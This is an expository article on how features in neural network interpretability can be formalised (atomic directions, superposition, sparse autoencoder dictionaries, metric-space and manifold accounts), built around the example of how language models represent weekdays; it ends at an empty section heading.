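# Formal representations of features in neural network interpretability: atomic, hierarchical, continuous and manifold-structured concepts

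## What is a feature, and what must a formal account of one specify?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its findings are claims that a network represents something, such as that a text is in Arabic, that a sentence concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, or that the day is a Tuesday. What the network represents is usually called a *feature*. Researchers disagree about what kind of mathematical object a feature is. Some treat it as a single direction that is either present or absent. Others treat it as a node in a tree, a point on a line or a circle, or a position on a more complicated surface. The disagreement matters in practice because the tools that search a network for features are built around an assumed answer.

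### Vocabulary

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer holds the input as a list of numbers. That list is the *activation*. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation at every layer. Most of the models that matter here are transformers, in which a layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

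$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's activation separately. Its input $h'_\ell$ is the activation after the attention term is added. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at combinations of neurons, and for that they need some geometry.

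An activation of $d$ numbers, often thousands, is an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow of length one. A *subspace*, such as a plane through the origin, is the set of all arrows that can be made by adding scaled copies of a few directions. The *dot product* of two arrows multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If one of the arrows is a direction, the dot product is how far the other extends along it. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product after scaling both arrows to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

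A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with the weights fitted so that the sum predicts a known property of the input, such as the year a text mentions. An accurate probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the network uses it.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Pictures of circles and curves inside language models are usually plots of the first two or three components, and the choice between two and three can change the shape a reader sees. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots weekday and month activations from Mistral 7B in three components. The points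 form a ring in the first two components but also rise and fall along the third.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for directions that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b)+b_e\big).$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction, and $z_i$ is the amount of it in this activation. $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b$ are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One unit $i$, together with its direction, is a *latent*. Training minimises

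$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

averaged over a great many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. What one would really like to penalise is the *number* of active latents. But as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which gives the training procedure nothing to follow, so the sum of sizes stands in for it. The stand-in has a loophole. The autoencoder could shrink every $z_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, and collect a lower penalty without being any sparser. Fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one closes it. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

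Probes, PCA and autoencoders only observe. To find out whether something in an activation affects what the model does, researchers intervene. *Steering* changes an activation during a run, often by adding a multiple of some direction, and then looks at the output. *Activation patching* takes the replacement from another run of the same model. It can be surgical: Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, swap only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace,

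$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt, $h_c$ from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Suppose the original prompt asks for the month two months after April and the other prompt is about six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else, the patched model should answer December.

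### Property, direction, primitive

None of this vocabulary defines a feature, and usage varies a good deal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that are called features in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons, linear directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and components of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

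All four are parts of the model. Yet researchers also apply the word "feature" to curves, positive sentiment and the Golden Gate Bridge, which are not parts of any model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that philosophers have long distinguished the *content* of a representation, which is what it is about, from its *vehicle*, which is the internal item that carries the content. The distinction is useful because questions about content and questions about vehicles must be answered separately. For example, researchers could establish that a language model represents its user's age without knowing whether it does so with one neuron, a slanted direction or a curved surface.

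The literature defines features in both ways. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for the basic set of directions from which more complicated meaningful directions can be built. Barez and colleagues also define a feature as a vehicle, but more generally, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, distinguishes three terms. The *feature* is a pattern in the input, the *feature vector* is the direction that encodes it, and the *feature activation* is the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present.

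In a more ambitious sense, a feature is a primitive of the computation, meaning one of the variables that the network's algorithm uses. This fits the comparison researchers often make between interpretability and decompiling a program. They hope that the directions they find are primitives, but an SAE doesn't guarantee this, because its training loss depends only on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not on what later layers do with the activations. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the effects on later layers can then serve as an independent check. Many researchers skipped this check when they labelled features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) observes that existing automated pipelines described the inputs that activate a feature but not what the feature promotes in the model's output.

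Property, vehicle and primitive can all differ, as they do when the language model Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August. The relevant property of the input is a month of the year. The vehicle, at the token "August", is a position on a circle, because the model's activations for the twelve months lie in a ring. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds six and eight to get fourteen, as it would for any sum, and converts fourteen to February only in later layers, rather than moving six steps round the ring. When they patched the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model in most cases answered with the sum (14 in this example, or occasionally 114) and never with a month. The variable that the model uses in the addition is therefore an ordinary number. The claim that Llama "has a month feature" is right about the property but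 misleading about the primitive, at least for this kind of question.

There may not be one correct list of primitives to find. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single true decomposition exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and researchers may be able to study networks the same way. The doubt about a single decomposition seems fair, but each formal account still makes claims about where activations lie and how they respond to intervention. Those claims can be false, so the choice between accounts is not a matter of taste.

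From here on, *feature* means the property of the input. The vectors that represent it keep their own names.

### The parts of a formal account

"The model represents the day of the week" is still not a claim that anyone could test. Modell and colleagues offer a formula that makes the missing pieces visible. They write the activation $\Psi(x)$ for an input $x$ as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\; \phi_f\big(z_f(x)\big),$$

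where $F(x)$ is the set of features present in the input. A formal account has to specify four things in this expression.

The *value space* $\mathcal{Z}_f$ is the set of values that the feature $f$ can take, and $z_f(x)$ is its value for the input $x$. For colour, a value might be a combination of hue, saturation and lightness. The feature "this text is in Arabic" plausibly has just one value. An account may also specify how far apart the values are, as Modell and colleagues do by defining a feature as a metric space, a set with a distance between its elements.

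The *strength* $\rho_f(x)$ is a number that is zero if the feature is absent and larger the more strongly the feature is present. It is separate from the value. For example, changing how strongly a text is about Tuesday does not bring it any closer to being about Wednesday.

The *map* $\phi_f$ assigns a unit vector to each value of the feature. This map determines the feature's shape inside the network, and accounts differ in how much they require of it. Some require that different values get different vectors, others that nearby values get nearby vectors, and others that distances between vectors match distances between values.

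The *combination rule* determines how the contributions of several features form one activation. The formula adds them. The linear representation hypothesis in its standard form is the special case in which each feature contributes one fixed direction.

Some made-up numbers show how the parts work together. Take an activation with three coordinates, the first two for the weekday and the third for "the text is in French". Let the map send Tuesday to $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and French to $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$. An input in which Tuesday has strength 2 and French has strength 1 then has the activation

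$$2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1).$$

Decoding it uses only the first two coordinates. Their length, $\sqrt{1.2^2+1.6^2}=2$, is the strength of the weekday feature, and their direction, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, identifies the value as Tuesday. Decoding is less exact in real networks, which seem to hold many more features than they have dimensions. The features' subspaces are then only approximately at right angles, so each reading picks up a little of the other features.

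A lot depends on addition, one of the four parts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that earlier writing, including his own team's, had treated as one. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. Olah considers linearity much the more fundamental claim. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights are open again.

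Scaling also constrains the map. If length represents intensity, each value corresponds to a whole ray from the origin, so a change of value must be a change of angle. This makes the representation of quantities such as temperature ambiguous. Suppose activations extend further along one direction the hotter the weather in the text. This could be a feature with a single value, "hot", at varying strength, or a feature with a range of values that the network encodes as length instead of angle. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so only an account that specifies what counts as value and what counts as strength can distinguish them. The two descriptions lead to different expectations about, for instance, a text that mentions mild weather with great emphasis.

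### The days of the week

Weekdays, which here and in the literature include Saturday and Sunday, are the standard example in this debate. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, call the ring of weekday activations the canonical example of a concept that a language model represents as a shape rather than a single direction, but they dispute what the ring means. Weekdays make a good example because there are only seven, everyone knows them, and it is not obvious how they are organised.

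The days of the week could be seven unrelated items, in which case it would be more natural to speak of seven features with one value each. They could form a tree that divides first into working days and weekend, then into individual days. They could lie on a line from Monday to Sunday, as in many calendars, or form a circle in which Monday follows Sunday. These structures differ in which days are close together. In the table below, distance on the tree is the number of branches on the path between two days, and distance on the line or circle is the number of days from one to the other by the shortest route. Distances can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

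| Structure | Monday–Tuesday | Monday–Friday | Friday–Saturday | Sunday–Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Line | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Circle | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Evidence from people does not settle how the days of the week are structured either. In *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) asked 502 respondents over an ordinary week what day it felt like. More than a third (37.5%) named the wrong day, and about three quarters of those errors were the day immediately before or after, which fits a line or a circle and counts against a set of unrelated items. In a second sample, taken in a week that for most respondents began with a public holiday, Monday tended to feel like Sunday. This fits a circle, where the two days are neighbours, better than a line that runs from Monday to Sunday. But a tree that separates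 the working week from the weekend can also explain the confusion, since a Monday without work resembles a weekend day, and the researchers suggest that people may sort days this way. Associations with the day names were strongly negative for Monday, strongly positive for Friday and graded in between, which fits a line covering only the working week. All these structures are present in how people talk about days, so a model that learns from human text could have picked up any of them, or several at once.

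The circle's value space could be either seven points that happen to form a ring or the whole ring, including the points between days. Olah gives "midnight on Tuesday" as an example of evidence for the continuous version. If a model represents it as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days would seem to mean something. Each candidate structure (seven separate items, a tree, a line, seven points in a ring or an unbroken ring) implies a different arrangement of activations, and different behaviour when an experimenter pushes an activation from one day towards the next.

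## When is a feature simply present or absent?

The smallest possible value space has one member. A text is in Arabic or it isn't, and if it is, the only thing left to vary is how strongly. The map $\phi_f$ then returns the same unit vector every time. Call that vector $d_f$. If every feature is like this, the activation for an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = b + \sum_f \rho_f(x)\, d_f, \qquad \rho_f(x) \ge 0,$$

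where $b$ is a constant offset and all but a few of the strengths $\rho_f(x)$ are zero. This is the atomic account. It is the usual reading of the *linear representation hypothesis*, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. Because strengths are never negative, the account has no use for the direction opposite to $d_f$, so positive and negative sentiment would have to be two atoms.

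In the atomic account, features satisfy addition and scaling, the two linearity properties that Olah separates from one-dimensionality in Anthropic's 2024 update. The account also claims that each feature has just one direction, which is harder to test than linearity. Many of the results cited for the hypothesis come from linear probes or from adding a vector to an activation. Olah points out that these are evidence of linearity, and they could look the same if features had several dimensions. Suppose the weekdays do lie on a ring. Scaling the Tuesday point traces a ray from the origin that behaves like an atomic Tuesday feature, so a researcher who probes only for Tuesday will find a direction under either account.

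### Room for more features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, too few if every name, topic and turn of phrase needs its own. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This works because few features are active at once.

In high dimensions there are a great many such directions. The cosine similarity of two random directions scatters around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The chance that a given pair has a cosine larger than $t$, positive or negative, is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. A set of $m$ directions has fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so a set in which no pair exceeds $t$ must exist whenever

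$$m \le e^{dt^2/4}.$$

With $t = 0.1$, every angle is within six degrees of a right angle, and the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to about 780 million. Allowing cosines up to 0.2 in the original 4,096 dimensions raises it to about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The price is interference. Reading a feature with a dot product gives

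$$h \cdot d_f = \rho_f + \sum_{g \ne f} \rho_g\,(d_g \cdot d_f),$$

leaving out the offset. If a hundred other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the reading is typically off by about 0.16. If all hundred happen to lean the same way with a cosine of 0.1, it is off by 10 and worthless.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many dimensions are needed to rule out the bad case. With $k$ features active at strengths of at most 1, the error is certain to be below $\epsilon$ if every cosine is below $\epsilon/k$. Putting $t = \epsilon/k$ into the formula above gives $d = 4k^2 \ln m/\epsilon^2$. They prove that growth as $k^2 \log m$ is sufficient, and nearly necessary, for linear probes to recover the strengths. A non-linear decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. This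 difference shows that *linear representation* (activations are sums of feature vectors) is a separate hypothesis from *linear accessibility* (a dot product can recover each strength), though researchers often treat them as one. For a million features, ten of them active, and an error below 0.5, the linear construction would need about 22,000 dimensions. Llama has fewer than a fifth of that, so if it stores features on this scale, it probably relies on the bad case being rare.

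The vector that writes a feature into the activation also need not be the vector that reads it out, called its probe. To adapt an example from Garg and colleagues, let *cat* add $(1, 0)$ to the activation and *happy* add $(0.6, 0.8)$. These vectors overlap heavily, yet the probe $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for *cat* and 0 for *happy*. Each feature's probe has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' vectors, but those vectors don't have to be nearly at right angles to each other. "The direction for cat" could therefore mean either the vector that writes *cat* or its probe, even in a perfectly atomic network.

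Nor does every overlap matter equally. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two dictionary directions as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

the overlap multiplied by the average product of the two strengths. It is zero for latents that never fire together, however similar their directions are. A single token is seldom about both Tuesday and Friday, so seven atomic weekdays could sit close together at little cost by this measure. Finding the weekday vectors bunched up is not, then, enough to show that they form one feature.

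### What the account predicts

If the account is right, a single direction is enough to measure, remove or strengthen a feature. The dot product of the activation with a suitable probe gives $\rho_f$, plus a little interference. Subtracting $\rho_f d_f$ removes the feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding a multiple of $d_f$ makes the model behave as if the feature were more strongly present, without otherwise changing what the text is about.

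If a network has a fixed list of atoms, a small sparse autoencoder should find the most common ones, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. One with more latents than there are atoms should have some latents that never fire. Splitting an atom between two latents would not help, because both would need the same direction.

The early evidence was encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and trained an autoencoder on each. They paired every latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons paired the same way. A latent that fires on Arabic script had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. The two Arabic latents' effects on the output were much less correlated (0.23), though both promoted Arabic tokens. The low correlation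 came mainly from the many tokens on which either latent had only small effects.

Detection is less reliable than this suggests. Researchers usually check that the concept is present when a latent fires, and more rarely that the latent fires when the concept is present. In the same update from Anthropic, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried the second, harder check. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to a concept, then measured how often the matching latent fired on the relevant ones. The latents did not match their labels perfectly, and the researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update's results like remarks at a lab meeting, but if this result holds up, one direction is not always enough even to detect a topic.

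### What larger dictionaries find

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes. In the smallest, with 512 latents, one latent fired on all Base64 text. In the next, with 4,096, three latents fired on Base64, one mostly on letters, one mostly on digits and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. The largest, with 16,384, had many more Base64 latents. They named this *feature splitting*.

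The "base64" latent split, which appears to count against atomic features, but the finer latents mark distinctions that the model uses. The digit latent, for example, gives much less support to another digit as the next token, which is correct, since the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the true features form tight clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary returns a blurred summary of each cluster. If so, "base64" was never an atom, and its splitting is not evidence against atoms in general. That is a fair reply, but it can be made about any latent that splits, and the prediction loses its force unless the splitting eventually stops. They also saw latents merge as the dictionary grew, so the pattern of refinement was more complicated than a tree. Merging is harder for the conjecture to explain,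 because a blurred summary should split into finer latents rather than merge with its neighbours.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added latent improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of activations, it carries information that the autoencoder lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice.

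Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these is for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The atomic account predicts new latents like these. But some of the other latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger autoencoder had fused them.

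The training loss explains why that might happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six atoms, and a blue square activates *blue* and *square* at strength 1 each, in perpendicular directions. Two separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and so incurs a smaller penalty. An autoencoder with enough latents to spare therefore achieves a lower loss by learning all nine combinations than by learning the six atoms.

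To see whether real latents are composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the dictionary directions of the first instead of on activations. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents that include scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

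This shows that many dictionary directions share interpretable components, but it is weaker evidence that the network builds Einstein from those components. The meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and one component of the Einstein direction, a capital E, is hardly part of the concept of Einstein. The shared components are also compatible with atomic features. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that similar features get similar directions because they promote similar outputs. If so, the vectors for Einstein and Marie Curie would share a component that a meta-SAE would find, whether or not the network ever uses "scientist" to build either of them. Telling these explanations apart would require intervening on the components to see what later layers do with them.

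### Differences between training runs

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random seeds and got substantially different latents (described in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). If there were a single list of atoms and autoencoders found it, the runs should have produced the same list in a different order.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, they compared shorter training runs with a reference run of 500 million tokens. At 25 and 50 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as the reference did. However, only 29% of the latents strictly matched a latent in the reference after 50 million tokens, up from 2% after 5 million. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally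 well with mostly different latents, although the increase suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries would converge under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same directions. The training loss does not guarantee this, and nobody has shown that it holds for a language model.

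Two other studies that they summarise make the disagreement look less arbitrary. Lan and colleagues found that different dictionaries span similar spaces even when their individual latents differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run. We would expect roughly this pattern if the network represented something in a plane and each autoencoder learned different axes for that plane. The second study also gives the atomic account some support, since the latents that contribute more are more likely to recur.

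Whether those latents are atoms is less clear. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders, weighting each latent by its average share of the total activation instead of counting all latents equally, as the usual scores do. The ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. Sparser dictionaries also tended to spread activation less evenly across latents, doing so in 17 of 18 configurations for GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang leave open whether pressure for sparsity splits features more finely or mainly concentrates activation in a few latents.

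They also note that checking a latent's label against random text can miss errors. For example, a latent might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only one token in ten thousand. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so it would not reveal that a label covering only Socrates was incomplete.

### Bad dictionaries or a wrong account?

These are all failures of dictionaries. Even if all of a network's features were atomic, training an autoencoder for sparsity would still favor fusing *blue* with *square*. Autoencoders also have other faults, such as *absorption*, in which one latent takes over part of another's role. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist and conclude only that larger autoencoders are unlikely to find them. They studied two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

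The best-known argument against the account itself is more conceptual. In *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak reading is that networks represent many features as directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for this, including the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request and "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model in which the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up. The strong reading is that such directions are all there is, so a long enough catalogue of them would describe the whole computation. Finding many atomic features does little to support the strong reading.

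Part of his case is that an atom need not stand for something a person could recognise in the text, as researchers tend to assume. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might well represent a counter with its own direction. That direction would be a perfectly good atom, but the text that activates it might reveal nothing about what it represents.

Smith also doubts that everything a model knows has a direction. Olah, in the Anthropic update, reports that a dictionary with 13 million latents had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also knows about small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah reckons that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and so at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Smith objects to the step from knowledge to features. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel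 Dennett, he argues that a system can represent something *tacitly*, through the way it behaves, with no internal item that stands for it. For example, a chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a representation of the rule for knights. If much of Claude's knowledge is tacit in this sense, the dictionary is not missing latents for it.

Training ever larger autoencoders will not settle whether a true list of features exists. Smith notes that a large enough autoencoder could assign one latent to every training example, which would make the catalogue complete but useless. If a true list existed, he would expect a wide enough or well enough tuned autoencoder to converge on it, but he knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models. A structure that clearly does something in the network but is hard to express in terms of single directions would count against the strong reading.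 His example is *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which found a group of GPT-2 latents that jointly form a cycle of weekdays. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He still considers the atomic picture more defensible without the claim that people can interpret the atoms, though he remains sceptical of that version too.

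The strong reading currently has little support, and the weak one is hard to deny. This leaves open whether any particular feature is atomic. Arabic script behaves much as an atom should, but the weekdays may not. Smith also asks whether *dog* is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether *greyhound* is simpler. A list of atoms can include both, but the formula doesn't place *greyhound* any closer to *dog* than to *Arabic*.

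## What does defining a feature as a metric space add?

Modell and colleagues define a feature $f$ as a metric space $(\mathcal{Z}_f, d_f)$, which is a set of values $\mathcal{Z}_f$ with a function $d_f$ that gives the distance between any two of them. Related items, such as *greyhound* and *dog*, can then be values of a single feature, and the distance between them can represent how close they are.

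### Distances between values

A rule $d$ counts as a metric if, for any values $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$d(a,a)=0,\qquad d(a,b)>0 \ \text{ if } a\neq b,\qquad d(a,b)=d(b,a),\qquad d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c).$$

The last condition, the triangle inequality, means that going from $a$ to $c$ by way of $b$ is never shorter than going directly. These conditions are mild, but they rule out "days until" as a metric, because Monday comes three days after Friday while Friday comes four days after Monday. The circular distance between weekdays is the smaller of the two counts, so it loses the direction of time, which a model needs to answer calendar questions.

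The definition covers all the candidates discussed so far. An atomic feature is a metric space with one point, so its only distance is zero. A hierarchical feature is a discrete set of values with distances measured along the branches of a tree. A continuous feature can be an interval with distance $|x-y|$, a circle with distance measured along the arc, or a higher-dimensional space, such as a plane with straight-line distance. Modell and colleagues present the definition as a compromise between the flat or spherical spaces common in learning theory and the curved spaces with symmetry groups used in work on disentanglement.

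They also assume that a feature has a single value in every input where it is present. This assumption distinguishes one weekday feature with seven equally distant values from seven atomic weekday features. A shop sign that reads "open Tuesdays and Fridays" activates two of the atomic features, but it isn't clear what value it has for the single weekday feature.

The definition doesn't say which metric a feature has, and most sets of values allow many. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and let every branch of the tree have length one. For two different days $i$ and $j$, the four structures compared earlier become these metrics:

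| Metric | Distance between $i$ and $j$ | Monday–Friday | Monday–Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 2 within the working week or the weekend, 4 between them | 2 | 4 |
| Line | $\lvert i-j\rvert$ | 4 | 6 |
| Circle | $\min(\lvert i-j\rvert,\ 7-\lvert i-j\rvert)$ | 3 | 1 |

Distances in a network have arbitrary units, so we compare their ratios. The distance from Monday to Sunday divided by the distance from Monday to Friday is 1 if all distances are equal, 2 on the tree, 1.5 on the line and 1/3 on the circle. If the activations preserved these ratios, measuring those two distances would be enough to distinguish the four accounts. But preserving ratios is a strong condition, and Modell and colleagues begin with a weaker one.

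### From values to vectors

Their formula for an activation, introduced earlier, comes in two steps. The first is

$$\Psi(x)=\sum_{f\in F(x)}\rho_f(x)\,v_f(x),\qquad v_f(x)\in V_f,\quad \|v_f(x)\|=1.$$

The only new symbols are $v_f(x)$, the unit vector that feature $f$ contributes for input $x$, and $V_f$, the subspace it lies in. If $v_f(x)$ is the same for every input, the formula reduces to the atomic account. Otherwise, the formula lets $v_f(x)$ be any unit vector in $V_f$, so two texts about Tuesday could have completely different weekday vectors.

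The second step ties the vector to the value. According to the *continuous correspondence hypothesis*, there is a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi_f$ from values to unit vectors such that

$$v_f(x)=\phi_f\big(z_f(x)\big)$$

for every input. "One-to-one" means that different values get different vectors, and "continuous" means that a small enough change of value makes only a small change in the vector. The equation also implies that nothing except the value affects the vector. A Tuesday in a train timetable and a Tuesday in a love letter may differ in strength and in everything else the text is about, but their weekday vectors have to be the same.

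The hypothesis implies that values close together map to vectors close together. Interpretability researchers usually want to infer the converse, that vectors close together represent values close together, but in general this doesn't follow. For example, suppose the value space is the interval $[0, 365)$, measured in days, with distance $|x-y|$, and the map wraps this interval once around a circle. The map is continuous and one-to-one, yet it places the last minute of 31 December next to the first minute of 1 January, although the two are almost 365 days apart in the value space.

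Modell and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every value space is *compact*, meaning that every infinite sequence of values has a subsequence that converges to a value in the space. Suppose the vectors $\phi(z_1), \phi(z_2), \dots$ approach $\phi(z)$ while the values $z_1, z_2, \dots$ stay at least some fixed distance from $z$. By compactness, a subsequence of these values converges to another value $z'$, and by continuity their vectors approach $\phi(z')$. But the same vectors approach $\phi(z)$, so $\phi(z)=\phi(z')$, which contradicts the assumption that the map is one-to-one.

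In the calendar example, requiring compactness restores the missing endpoint, day 365. That day would need its own vector, but continuity would force it onto the vector for day 0, so the wrapped map no longer qualifies. If the distance wraps round, so that the end of December is close to the start of January, the dates form a circle, which is compact, and a loop is the right image for it.

A map that is continuous in both directions is a *homeomorphism*. It preserves properties that bending and stretching don't change, such as the number of separate pieces, the holes and the branching points. The account therefore predicts that the unit vectors for an interval form an unbroken curve that neither closes nor crosses itself, those for a circle form a loop, and those for a set of $m$ values form $m$ points.

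The shape can otherwise be quite irregular. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022), which developed the statistical model behind this account, gives an example with a known value space, using photographs of a car taken from camera positions five degrees apart on a circle. Each photograph is a list of 110,592 numbers, but in the first three principal components the photographs lie along a bent and twisted loop. Even a knotted loop would satisfy the prediction, because it is homeomorphic to a circle.

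### Seven points have only one topology

For the days of the week, the topological prediction rules out almost nothing. With only seven days, there is a smallest distance between any two of them, and no other day lies closer to Tuesday than that. Continuity constrains a map only at arbitrarily small distances, so every map from the seven days is continuous. All four metrics therefore give the days the same topology, and the continuous correspondence hypothesis reduces to the claim that the seven days have seven different vectors. Given seven such vectors, all 5,040 ways of matching them to the days are homeomorphisms, including those that scramble the order of the week.

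Whiteley and colleagues work through the case of three points. They remark that it may look trivial, but it is central to how they treat clusters. The seven weekdays are also separate points, so only distances can show whether they are structured as unrelated items, a tree, a line or a circle. Topology would help if the value space were the whole ring, including times such as midnight on Tuesday, because its image would then have to be an unbroken loop.

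Having more values doesn't strictly solve the problem, because the hundred years of the twentieth century and the 365 dates of the calendar are still finite sets. The prediction of an unbroken curve applies to a continuum, which experimenters can only sample, so they have to decide how close two activations must be to count as neighbours on the curve.

### Years, dates and colours

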